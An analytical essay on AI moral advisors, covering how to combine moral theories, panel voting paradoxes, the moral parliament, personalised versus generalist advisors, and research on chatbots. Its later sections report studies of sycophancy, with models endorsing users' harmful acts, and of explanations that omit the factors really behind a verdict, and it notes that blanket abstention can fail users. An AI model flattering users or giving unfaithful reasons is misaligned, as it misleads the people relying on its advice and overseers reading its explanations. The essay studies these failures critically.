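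This solves the problem but gives every theory an equal say in every decision, however trivial the theory considers it. View 2 would have as much influence over a decision about one baby as over one about a new coal-fired power station. Kyle Bogosian, whose procedure Takeshita and his co-authors adapted, wanted to measure the spread over a representative range of actions, so that a theory could treat a particular decision as minor. Takeshita's team found such a range hard to choose and used only the options at hand.

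The combined system matched crowdworkers' labels on 82.3% of short common-sense items, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the separate models. That is a good result for models that had not trained on those items, but it measures agreement with common opinion, which Takeshita and colleagues wanted to correct by using moral theories. The system's versions of those theories are also rather rough. Crowdworkers, not philosophers, wrote the training examples, and for utilitarianism they rated only the well-being of the person described, whereas a utilitarian counts everyone affected. Three doctoral students in philosophy accepted the system's answer in 14 of 16 comparisons and Delphi's in 13, but none of the comparisons involved a hard dilemma. Two of the students thought that neither system would help a non-expert, because neither gave reasons.

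Szabo and Modgil point out that a theory may be easier to apply to some options than to others. They imagine a firefighting robot that can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient from a burning hospital under blockade. Predicting how many people the insulin would save takes more time and computing power than the robot has. Szabo and Modgil therefore let the circumstances change the credence in each theory separately for each option.

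In one of Szabo and Modgil's examples, saving the insulin scores higher than saving the patient under two versions of utilitarianism, by 1 to 0 under the first and 4 to 3 under the second. The robot's credences in the two versions are 0.6 and 0.4 when it assesses the insulin, but 0.13 and 0.87 when it assesses the patient. Expected choiceworthiness is then 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient even though the insulin scores higher under both theories. Szabo and Modgil compare this with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, individual departments admitted women at higher rates than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate.

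They regard the result as a reason to take circumstances seriously, but it looks more like a reason not to handle them this way. Forecasts of a child's emissions over a century are uncertain, but an app can allow for that by averaging view 2's scores over a range of forecasts. If it instead lowered the couple's credence in view 2 for one option only, it could recommend something that every view the couple takes seriously ranks below an alternative.

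### Majorities that contradict themselves

Rules for combining people's judgements have a different problem when the judgements include reasons. Suppose the three members of an ethics panel agree that Ann and Greg should not have a child if and only if two premises are true: the child would seriously harm the climate, and serious harm of this kind outweighs the wish for a family.

| | The child would do serious harm | Such harm outweighs the wish for a family | They should not have a child |
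|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. An app that displayed the most popular verdict with the most popular reasons would show Ann and Greg that they may have a child, then list two reasons that together rule it out.

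The app's makers can avoid the contradiction by putting only the premises to a vote and deriving the verdict from the results, or by putting only the verdict to a vote. Voting on the premises produces reasons that support the answer, which matters if the couple want to argue with it. But the app would then tell them not to have a child even though two of the three experts think they may.

Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, built a system that works from premises. It uses a Reddit forum where commenters say who was at fault in a quarrel, which also supplied some of Delphi's training data. The language model GPT-5.1 reads each comment and records whether the commenter thinks the poster did harm, intended it, showed empathy and apologised. It also rates the comment from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including justification, fairness and freedom from bias. These ratings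 determine the comment's weight, which can be up to 50.

A constraint solver, a program that searches for the true or false values that best satisfy a set of conditions, then settles each of the four points in the way that overrules the least total weight. A fixed table turns the result into a verdict. The poster is not at fault if there was no harm, and is at fault if the harm was intentional. If the harm was accidental, the verdict depends on whether the poster showed empathy or apologised.

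Munir and colleagues say that the solver enforces logical consistency, but they set no conditions linking the four points, so it takes a weighted majority on each. This leaves it open to the discursive dilemma. Suppose a post has three comments of equal weight. The first commenter thinks the poster did harm on purpose, the second thinks the harm was accidental and the poster apologised, and the third thinks the poster acted on purpose but harmed nobody. Two commenters see harm and two see intent, so the table's verdict is that the poster is at fault, although only the first commenter would agree.

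The system's verdict differed from the forum's on 372 of 600 posts (62%). In most of these cases, the forum cleared the poster and the system blamed them. Munir and colleagues attribute the stricter verdicts to careful commenters, who notice what posters leave out and are less likely to follow the crowd. That may be part of the reason, but voting on the premises could also produce some of the strictness. The 62% is also less striking than it sounds, because the forum takes its official verdict from the single comment with the most upvotes, not from a count of all comments. The researchers also deliberately chose posts on which commenters were sharply divided, where almost any other rule would often give a different answer.

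The evidence that the new verdicts are sensible is that they agreed with human reviewers on 86% of 50 contentious posts. Three reviewers judged the posts without seeing the forum's verdict or the solver's findings on the four points. The paper acknowledges that the reviewers were few and fairly similar to one another, and that only one of them reviewed each post. Nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have agreed with the first, and that could make a large difference because the posts were chosen for being contentious.

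The weights also depend on GPT-5.1's judgement of which comments are fair, principled and unbiased. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, go further and replace the commenters with language models. Several models score each dilemma, and those whose scores fit the emerging consensus more reliably have more influence on it. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for coherence, not correctness. The caution is justified, because models trained on much the same text may share a prejudice, and this method would then rate the one model without it as unreliable.

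### The moral parliament

*Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009), a blog post about joint work with Toby Ord, suggests a way to combine moral theories without putting them on a common scale. A person imagines a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain, then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea and recommends a particular voting rule.

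In an ordinary parliament, a party with 51% of the seats can ignore everyone else. To prevent this, the delegates in the moral parliament are assumed to believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a small party's votes are then worth bargaining for. But a real lottery would occasionally select an option that almost nobody supports, so the option with the most votes actually wins. Real politicians would soon notice this, but the delegates are imaginary, so the theory can assume that they continue to believe in the lottery.

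Ann and Greg's parliament would have 45 delegates for view 1, 35 for view 2 and 20 for view 3. If every delegate voted for their favourite option, they would expect a 45% chance of a child, a 35% chance of childlessness and a 20% chance of adoption. On view 1's scores, that lottery is worth 0.45 × 10 + 0.20 × 8 = 6.1, while adopting for certain is worth 8. The lottery is worth 4.9 on view 2, against 7 for adopting, and 3.4 on view 3, against 10. All three groups therefore do better by agreeing to adopt. If view 2's scores were multiplied by ten, its delegates would compare 49 with 70 and still agree. The duty to have children, which has a 1% probability, would get one delegate, however high its stakes.

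The deal could still fall through. If view 2's delegates alone switched to adoption, view 1's delegates would do better to keep voting for a child, since a 45% chance of a child and a 55% chance of adoption is worth 8.9 to them. View 2's delegates have a similar incentive to wait for view 1's delegates to switch. If neither group switches, having a child wins with 45 votes. The outcome therefore depends on whether delegates can make binding agreements, and Newberry and Ord allow deals without fully specifying how the bargaining works. They admit that doing so might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

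Their main objection to their own proposal is that its answers can form a cycle. Suppose three theories have equal credence. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If a couple asked an app about two options at a time, it could therefore send them from one option to the next indefinitely.

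Considering many decisions together reduces the problem, because delegates can then give way on matters they care little about in return for votes on those they care about most. Bostrom imagines someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism, who might give part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. Ann and Greg's parliament might let them have a child if they gave up flying and meat. That could be better advice than any of the three answers they gave the app to choose from. But the app would have to look beyond that one question to much more of their lives to find it, and Newberry and Ord concede that a parliament covering every decision would be far too complicated to use.

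*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) proposed that an AI could simulate such a parliament to decide how to act, but warned that this would not guarantee good behaviour. Language models can play the delegates, but they may not bargain well. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a model play three representatives, each trying to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative proposed a plan, which needed all three votes to pass. Two of the four available plans would have benefited every group, so a random choice would have put one of them to the vote about half the time. The groups reached a mutually beneficial agreement in only 6 of 60 games. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31.

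Ali also describes an earlier study in which GPT-4.1 played the representatives. Majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, all at one group's expense, while unanimity passed only two, both of which helped everyone. These representatives wanted payoffs and did not speak for moral theories, so the results may not carry over exactly. Still, the parliament is attractive mainly because its delegates find compromises, and the model often missed ones that simple arithmetic would have found. An app could calculate possible compromises first and show them to its delegates.

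A related method simulates bargaining between the people affected instead of between theories. A prompt in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) tells a model to list everyone involved, think of possible solutions, including ones nobody has mentioned, and work out what rational negotiators seeking mutual benefit would agree on. The model must then treat that agreement as the moral answer. This seems sensible for a quarrel between neighbours. In Ann and Greg's case, somebody has to decide whether to include a child who may never exist and what people living in 2100 would demand, and those decisions would largely determine the outcome.

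### Giving more than one answer, or none

Instead of combining conflicting views, an app could report how opinion divides, set out several defensible answers or decline to recommend anything. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review methods for representing disagreement and distinguish aims that developers often conflate. A system may try to cover the range of views people hold, to answer from a perspective the user specifies, or to match the proportions in which a population holds each view. Developers need different evidence to show that a system meets each aim. For instance, producing ten different opinions doesn't show that a model covers the ones people hold.

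A model's overall figure can be right even when its figures for each group are wrong. In an example from the review, 80% of one group and 20% of another choose an option, and a model swaps the two percentages. If the groups are the same size, its overall figure of 50% is still correct. Similarly, an app might report the right national figure for approval of having a child but confuse the views of parents with those of childless people, which may be the comparison Ann and Greg care about. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani examined, 29 met their stricter criteria for inclusion. None of the 29 tested whether a system covers the range of views within a particular country or social group.

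Reporting the spread of opinion is honest, but it doesn't tell Ann and Greg what to do. If 60% of ethicists favour one option, the couple still have to decide how much that should count. A list of defensible answers has a similar weakness, because they already know that people defend having a child, adopting and remaining childless. The list becomes useful when each answer comes with the belief that would make it the right one. With the invented numbers, the app could tell them that adopting does best unless they think the climate matters more than about 4.6 times as much as a family, in which case they should remain childless. They might find that number impossible to judge, but they would know that their decision depends on how they weigh the climate against a family.

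Sometimes the reasons don't settle which option is better. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people whose own priorities conflict, such as someone who wants to save as many lives as possible and also to protect their family. If a questionnaire makes this person choose between their mother and a thousand strangers, they may answer almost at random, but the system will record a firm preference. Flanigan and Si distinguish this conflict from indifference, such as not caring whether a runaway trolley hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag. In their simulations, a system needed considerably fewer questions to learn people's preferences when they could report that they were undecided.

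An advisor could use the same distinction in its answers, because "We can't recommend either" might mean that the choice hardly matters or that it matters enormously and the reasons conflict. A couple who mistook one meaning for the other could toss a coin over a major decision or agonise for months over a trivial one.

Abstaining also has drawbacks. Peter, who can't see sexism for himself, and Adam, whose father's doctors are waiting, need an answer. An app that abstains whenever ethicists disagree would fail people on the questions for which they most want help. A company might prefer abstention simply because nobody can blame it for advice it didn't give. Declining to answer also isn't neutral when delay makes one outcome more likely. If Ann and Greg put off the decision for ten years, they will probably remain childless.

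An app could abstain more selectively by checking whether several reasonable rules agree. In the invented case, adopting ranks first under expected choiceworthiness, both with the original scores and after dividing them by the standard deviation. It also ranks first under the parliament if delegates can make binding deals. Having a child ranks first only under the rules that ignore the stakes, and remaining childless ranks first only with a large multiplier. That is enough agreement for the app to suggest adoption with an explanation. If every rule gave a different answer, the app should tell the user and make no recommendation.

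### Who may choose the rule

Different rules can give different answers, and Baum and Slavkovik argue that choosing between them is itself a moral decision. In their example, a content moderator must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Two considerations favour leaving it up, its historical importance and its place in the public domain, and one counts against it, the child's dignity. Removing it has one consideration for and one against. Given the same facts and values, the photograph stays if the moderator counts the considerations in favour, but neither option is acceptable if any single objection acts as a veto.

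In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested whether current models leave this choice to users. Two people had each rated five options, and the model had to recommend one for both. In the cases that mattered most, the option with the highest total rating differed from the one that was best for the less satisfied person, as in Ann and Greg's invented ratings. Du gave these cases to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus.

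When nobody had said who should choose the rule for trading off the two people's preferences, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of cases. When the user left that choice to the models, they recommended an option every time. When the user said the model should not make that choice, the models recommended a single option only once in 3,600 responses. They almost always explained which rule led to which option and asked the user to choose. They usually still gave a recommendation when both people had the same favourite, so the instruction did not just make them unhelpful.

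So the models can leave the choice to the user, but they rarely do so unless asked, and few users would think to ask. Ann and Greg could read a confident recommendation without realising that an equally reasonable rule would have given a different one.

Leaving the choice to the model also makes the outcome depend on which model a couple uses. In Du's first experiment, with computer-generated ratings, GPT and Qwen chose the option with the highest total about 80% of the time when free to pick the rule, and Claude did so 53% of the time. All three applied either rule perfectly when told which to use. Repeating an identical request changed the choice in 8% to 20% of cases. Du's cases involved ratings, such as those for films, rather than moral theories, but there is no obvious reason to expect models to be more consistent about ethics. A prompt in *MET* (2026), a method for moral reasoning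 in several languages, nevertheless has the model choose how to handle moral uncertainty. The options include committing to one theory, taking the most probable answer, maximising expected value and choosing the least harmful outcome.

Ann and Greg have a strong claim to choose the rule for their own disagreement, because they have to live with the result and with each other. A couple may reasonably decide that neither of them should be very unhappy, even if the total is lower. Their claim is weaker when the rule determines how much other people's interests count. They might tell the app to follow the likeliest view because it lets them have the child they want. If view 2 is true, the people harmed by the emissions had no say in that choice. The app's makers can't consult those people either, but they can set a default before they know which answer a couple hopes for. The makers could publish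 the default, let couples change it and show them whether each change alters the recommendation.

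## Fitting the advice to the user's own values

The makers of Ann and Greg's app would have fewer moral choices to defend if the couple supplied their own values. Giubilini and Savulescu designed their advisor to work this way. They began with the philosopher Roderick Firth's 1952 theory of what moral statements mean. On this theory, a moral statement is one to which an "ideal observer" would react in a certain way, for instance with approval.

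Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture and use all of them at once, has no personal stake, is unmoved by emotion, is consistent and is otherwise an ordinary person. Critics objected that no human fits this description. Giubilini and Savulescu agree, but think software could come closer than people do.

Their advisor keeps three of these features. It favours no person or outcome unless the user tells it to, it has no emotions to distort its advice, and it gives the same advice whenever the principles and the relevant facts are the same. It doesn't have to be an ordinary person, because its user is one. It also doesn't know everything, so it needs a rule for choosing which facts to look up. Firth couldn't give his observer such a rule, because a rule about which facts matter morally would have assumed what he was trying to define. The advisor takes the rule from its user.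 It looks up a restaurant's menu if the user cares about animals, and what it pays its staff if the user cares about fair pay.

The advice therefore means something different from the ideal observer's verdict, which would be the same for everyone. Two people who ask the advisor the same question can get opposite answers, and both are correct by the advisor's standard.

Giubilini and Savulescu add some practical options. People who want to be good Catholics but are unsure what that requires could use a version whose principles came from a Catholic expert. The advisor could rank several options by how well they fit the user's standards. Partners could share an advisor, which would remind one of them when booking a table that the other is vegetarian. If Ann and Greg shared one but gave the climate different weights, the advisor would again need an aggregation rule.

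### Whether this makes people more autonomous

Giubilini and Savulescu claim that the advisor would enhance its users' autonomy by helping them live up to principles they already hold. People often fall short of their principles because they lack information, because bias distorts their judgement or because they are in no state to act well. In the 1990s, for example, officials imposed military quarantines after outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India, but not for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which caused more illness and death. Officials who thought that only a grave threat justified quarantine might have decided differently if they had known the figures. Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest sensors that would warn people to postpone a difficult conversation when their blood sugar is low, since a study of married couples linked low glucose to aggression.

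The claim is convincing for people who lack only facts or self-control. But autonomy also includes deciding what to value, and here Lara and Deckers' objection that users remain too passive applies. Giubilini and Savulescu think that surprising advice can make people reconsider. A utilitarian advised to give away most of their income might decide to give a third, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding. This is reflective equilibrium, with the program supplying the awkward case. It depends on users treating a surprising answer as a reason to think. Those who trust the advisor completely may just obey it, while others may adjust the settings until they get an answer they like.

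### Users with bad, conflicting or mistaken views

An advisor that applied whatever principles its user held would serve even a psychopath. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore propose adding "moral filters" chosen with the help of experts. The advisor might, for example, never recommend killing or stealing, even though either can occasionally be justified. They defend the filters on the practical ground that liberal societies already enforce such rules on people who reject them.

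Filters like these would stop only the worst advice. Suppose a father believes that a daughter who marries against his wishes deserves punishment, and he asks how long he should refuse to see her. His plan is legal, and many families have shared his principle. An advisor that only applied his values would help him plan the punishment. If the experts tightened the filters to block this advice, they would put their own values above his, and the makers would again have to defend a moral choice.

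The philosopher Benjamin Lang discusses a similar problem in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025), with the example of someone who sincerely wants to eliminate disability, by force if necessary. One solution is to exclude values well outside mainstream moral debate. Lang has more faith in self-examination, and expects that people will tend to give up bad values when an advisor questions them closely. Some probably would, but Lang offers no evidence that this is typical, and the questioning could instead help an articulate bigot find better arguments for their views.

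When a user's views conflict, the advisor has to determine which should give way. If a manager believes in equal treatment but keeps rating applicants with foreign names as less suitable, the advisor should side with the principle. In Mark Twain's novel, however, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery despite believing that it is wrong to do so. An advisor that applied Huck's stated principles would have told him to hand Jim over.

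Mistaken beliefs about facts are the easiest to deal with. A mother who refuses a vaccine because she thinks it causes autism wants to protect her child, and the advisor serves that value by telling her that the vaccine does not cause autism.

In Møller's story for Media Evolution, Ann and Greg enter their moral commitments into an app. Their values are neither cruel nor contradictory, but the couple haven't ranked them, and the way the app asks for them could rank them without the couple noticing. Concern for the planet is clearly a moral commitment, but longing for a child looks more like a wish, and a disinterested advisor gives its user's wishes no special weight unless told to. The couple could fill in every box honestly and get the answer "remain childless" because there was no box for what they wanted most.

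### Applying, correcting and flattering

An advisor applies a user's values when it works out which option best fits those values, whether or not the user will like the answer. It corrects the user when it says that one of their factual beliefs, inferences or values is wrong. It flatters the user when it bases its answer on the approval the user seems to want.

Suppose Ann has told her sister that having a third baby was selfish, and she asks an AI advisor whether she was right to say so. If Ann has listed kindness to her family among her values, an advisor that applies them might say that the remark was unkind. One that also corrects her mistakes might add that she has overestimated the baby's emissions. A flattering advisor would praise her honesty, and could claim to have based its answer on her values. Ann couldn't detect the flattery from that answer alone, because she would also need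 to know what the advisor would have said if she had kept quiet. If it would have praised her tact, its praise for her honesty is no evidence that she was right to speak.

### The case against personalised advice

Leuenberger's objection to personalised advisors began as a commentary on the philosopher Matthieu Queloz's *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025). Queloz argues that "What should I do?" can be two different questions. The first is which action the relevant considerations favour, and anyone with enough knowledge could answer it. The second is what I am to do in light of those considerations, which only the person who has to act can answer. For example, someone who knows they have good reason to visit an aunt in hospital but badly wants to go to the beach may still be asking themselves what to do. Even a person who resolved always to obey an AI would have to decide when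 and how to act.

Queloz thinks this personal judgement matters most when values conflict and no system ranks them. He uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a "hard choice", in which neither option is better but the two aren't equally good. His example is choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting. People facing such a choice have to find out which considerations matter more to them, and doing so teaches them something about themselves. An AI's answer can be one input to that process.

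In *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, Muriel Leuenberger argues against an advisor that knows its user very well (Leuenberger, 2025). As Hohnen-Ford and colleagues summarise the argument, a personalised advisor extrapolates conservatively from the user's existing commitments, which leaves less room for moral development. Leuenberger prefers a generalist advisor that presents competing viewpoints.

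Suppose an app has access to ten years of Ann's messages, many of them about the climate. It could predict fairly well what the person who wrote them would say about having a child. But Ann may be asking partly because she isn't sure she is still that person, or wants to be. A generalist advisor would show her the reasoning that led people with the same worries to have a child, adopt or remain childless.

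*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a personalised model that allows for change. It would use a person's past and present data to show how their values have shifted, and would help them think about who they want to become. That partly answers Leuenberger, but a record of how Ann has changed might still lead the app to predict that she will keep changing in the same direction.

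Lang gives the best reply, although it is aimed at Queloz. Lang imagines an advisor that builds one model of its user as they are and another of who they would like to be, then gives advice meant to bring the two closer together. A user may sometimes reject the second model, as when a lapsed vegetarian says that giving up meat no longer matters to them. The model may have been wrong from the start, the person's values may have changed, or the person may be making excuses. An advisor would obstruct real change if it always held people to their old values, and would encourage excuses if it accepted every revision.

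Lang proposes what he calls co-reasoning, in which the advisor asks what has changed and gives its own reasons for doubt. A sudden, large change needs a better explanation than a small one, but the user still makes the decision. *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (Queloz, 2025), a reply to Leuenberger, finds limits in both personalised and generalist advisors. Queloz objects that a personalised model tries to predict what the person has to decide. Lang answers that this is a problem only for advisors that dictate the result.

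That seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Leuenberger. Lang mainly compares personalised advisors with systems that promote one fixed creed, such as Calvinism or utilitarianism, and an advisor that presents several viewpoints doesn't do that. Lang's rules also expect more explanation from people whose values change. The advisor will question Greg if he says that the climate has mattered less to him since he first held his nephew, but it has less reason to question him if he repeats what he said at 22, even though he may not have thought about it since. Lang's design would be better if it challenged old commitments as readily as new ones and showed users the competing viewpoints before asking which fits their values.

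In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz makes the political objection that personalised advice can treat an injustice as a matter of self-improvement. For example, an exhausted care worker whose employer won't hire enough staff might get coaching in patience. Similarly, an app that works out only what Ann and Greg's own values require may never mention that a child's emissions will depend heavily on energy and transport policy, which they could try to change by voting and campaigning.

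### How often chatbots flatter

Co-reasoning works only if the advisor will disagree with its user when necessary. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that chatbots often did not. They define social sycophancy as excessive affirmation of users' actions, views or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

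They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, and counted how often each one explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people had endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was on average 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum about quarrels, though the forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

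The best-known figure from the paper is that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The human rate was zero because of how the researchers chose the posts. A model would side with some posters if it made mistakes, and with many if it was lenient, even if it flattered no one. Having each party to a quarrel describe it, then checking whether the model sides with both, would test flattery more directly. Still, mistakes and leniency seem unlikely to explain all of the 51%, given how readily the same models endorsed forgery and lying.

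These models are from GPT-4o's generation, which newer ones have long since replaced, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often chatbots flatter people in late 2026. The second half of the paper is more relevant now because it measures how flattery affects people, whichever model produces it.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined a quarrel in which the forum had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a model that the researchers had set up either to affirm them or not. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they felt they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how the people who got flattering replies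 differed from the rest.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 2.07 points higher (62%) | 1.34 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.55 points higher (43%) | 1.04 points lower (21%) |
| Participant's own quarrel, live chat | 800 | 1.03 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

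The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, but a single conversation still made a clear difference. Neither a warm tone nor the label "AI" changed the effects significantly, so telling users that the advice comes from a machine would probably not protect them. One possible reason for the effect, suggested in the 2025 version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, is that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

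The experiments compared flattering replies with unflattering ones, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they later apologised.

In the second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the advisor was objective, which is an especially awkward finding for the ideal observer proposal. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor is supposed to be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and users who believed that would be less likely to notice when it was only agreeing with them. A flattering version would congratulate Greg and Ann on putting family first if Greg said they had decided to have a child, and on their concern for the planet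 if Ann said they had decided not to. Each might feel that an impartial judge had confirmed the decision.

### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

Users might not want flattery if they could choose between advisors. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people from the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas that each set two values against each other. Three scripted advisors replied to each dilemma. One recommended the option that fitted the participant's higher-scoring value and gave reasons based on that value. Another recommended the same option but gave reasons based on the competing value. The third gave reasons based on the higher-scoring value but recommended the opposite option.

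In one dilemma, the user has to choose between going to a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a user who scored higher on caring for others than on achievement, the first advisor recommended going because attending shows care. The second also recommended going, but because attending would strengthen the user's reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

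Participants were asked which advisor they would consult about a similar decision. In 40% of cases they chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite option, in 31% the one that matched both their values and their decision, and in 29% the one that matched only their decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative recommendation when it rests on something they care about. If so, this would favour Lang's co-reasoning.

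There is a simpler explanation, however. Two of the three advisors recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, so people who preferred that option split their choices between two advisors, while people who preferred the opposite option had only one to choose. If participants had ignored the reasons and wanted the opposite option 40% of the time, the advisor recommending it would have been chosen about 40% of the time and the other two about 30% each, which is almost exactly what happened. The two advisors that recommended the same option for different reasons also did about equally well, which suggests that the reasons mattered little. The researchers had written a fourth reply for each dilemma, recommending the opposite option for the other value's reasons, but didn't show it to participants. Including it would have helped to separate the two explanations.

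"Opposite" also means opposite to what participants' questionnaire answers implied, not to anything they said they wanted to do. Someone who scores high on caring for others may still want to skip the party. An advisor that tells this person to stay at home as a way of caring for the friend gives them a flattering excuse. A choice among scripted advisors can show which reply people like to read, but not whether they would reconsider a decision they had already made, or whether they would be right to.

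The researchers then asked whether participants would use the same advisors for new tasks, such as responding to an apology, donating to charity or screening job applicants. This time no advisor was reliably more popular than the others. Participants refused all three 12% of the time when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The 12% and 38% figures are the easiest to compare because they cover the same six tasks, while the drafting tasks were different. All the choices were hypothetical, so participants faced no consequences from letting an advisor act.

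People with stronger values, meaning a larger gap between their scores for the competing values, were more likely to refuse help. The third of participants with the weakest values refused in 5% of their choices about consulting, compared with 17% for the third with the strongest. For drafting, the figures were 16% and 41%. People with the strongest values seem the least likely to want an advisor that applies its users' own values, even though their values would give it the clearest guidance.

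## What the advisor should disclose, and whether its reasons are real

Møller's app shows Ann and Greg only a verdict, so they can't tell whether it has applied their values or flattered them. It could also show them where its data came from, how it settled disagreement, its reasons for the verdict and how uncertain it is, each of which would let them check something different.

Users could learn from information about the data whose views the app was trained on. They might find that nearly all its articles are in English, or that its survey left out people who had adopted. They still wouldn't know whether those views are right, or how much any one source affected the answer. The app's makers may not know enough about the data themselves. Jiang and colleagues were unusually open about Delphi, publishing its code and models and letting researchers request its training data. But they had no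 direct access to the crowdworkers behind the original datasets, so they could only repeat whatever demographic details the earlier papers reported.

Knowing how the app settled disagreement would let the couple see whether the recommendation depends on a choice they would reject. Few people have heard of expected choiceworthiness, so knowing what would change the recommendation would help them more than knowing the rule's name.

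The reasons would let them check the app's facts and logic and see whether the argument fits their lives. If the argument assumes that a family needs a large suburban house, but they plan to stay in a small flat, they can discount that part.

An estimate of uncertainty would help the couple decide how much weight to give the answer. The uncertainty may be about facts, such as emissions in 2080, or about a moral question, such as whether parents are responsible for their grandchildren's flights. The model may also be unstable and give a different answer when the couple reword their question. The tone of an answer is a poor guide to either its uncertainty or its stability. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) scores the tone of a model's explanations by counting confident words and subtracting hesitant ones, and it measures the stability of the verdicts separately.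 To measure stability, an app could ask the model the couple's question many times and report how often the answer changed.

In Møller's story, the verdict is that they should remain childless. The sample disclosure below could accompany that verdict. It uses the weights from the earlier example, in which the climate counts ten times as much, and the other details are made up.

| Subject | What Ann and Greg would read |
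|---|---|
| Data | We used 212 articles, nearly all in English and published since 2005, and a survey of 3,000 British adults. Few of the authors write from a religious point of view. |
| Disagreement | We counted avoidable emissions as ten times as serious as missing out on a family. If you would count them as less than about 4.6 times as serious, our recommendation changes to adoption. |
| Reasons | Our forecast of emissions by your child and later descendants made the most difference. Without the descendants, we would have recommended adoption. Changing your ages and income made no difference. |
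| Uncertainty | We put your question to the model 50 times in different words, and it recommended remaining childless 41 times. The emissions forecast could be three times too high. |

The entry on reasons reports what happened when the makers changed the couple's details. It omits the model's own argument because that may have little to do with how the model reached its verdict.

### Why a fluent justification may not be faithful

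A faithful explanation gives the reasons that contributed to the output. A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns models against stating factors that did not influence the output or leaving out factors that did.

A language model can easily reach a verdict for one reason and give another. It produces both the verdict and the justification by predicting the next piece of text, and its training data contain countless verdicts followed by respectable reasons. Developers then reward the answers that people rate highly, and the raters can see whether a reason sounds good but not whether it affected the verdict. Suppose Ann asks whether to have a baby and mentions that her dog has just died, which makes the model more likely to say yes. Its explanation would probably be about the value of family life. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026)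 cites research in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanations help others predict its answers to other questions. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. The researchers then picked a second question that differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. Five other models predicted the first model's answer to this second question, once knowing only its original answer and once after also reading its explanation. If the explanation gives the real reasons, the prediction made after reading it should be better.

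The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% of the time with it, they have gained 9 points out of a possible 30, which gives a score of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations carry real information. But the average score was lowest on moral dilemmas from the Moral Machine project, at 6%, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors.

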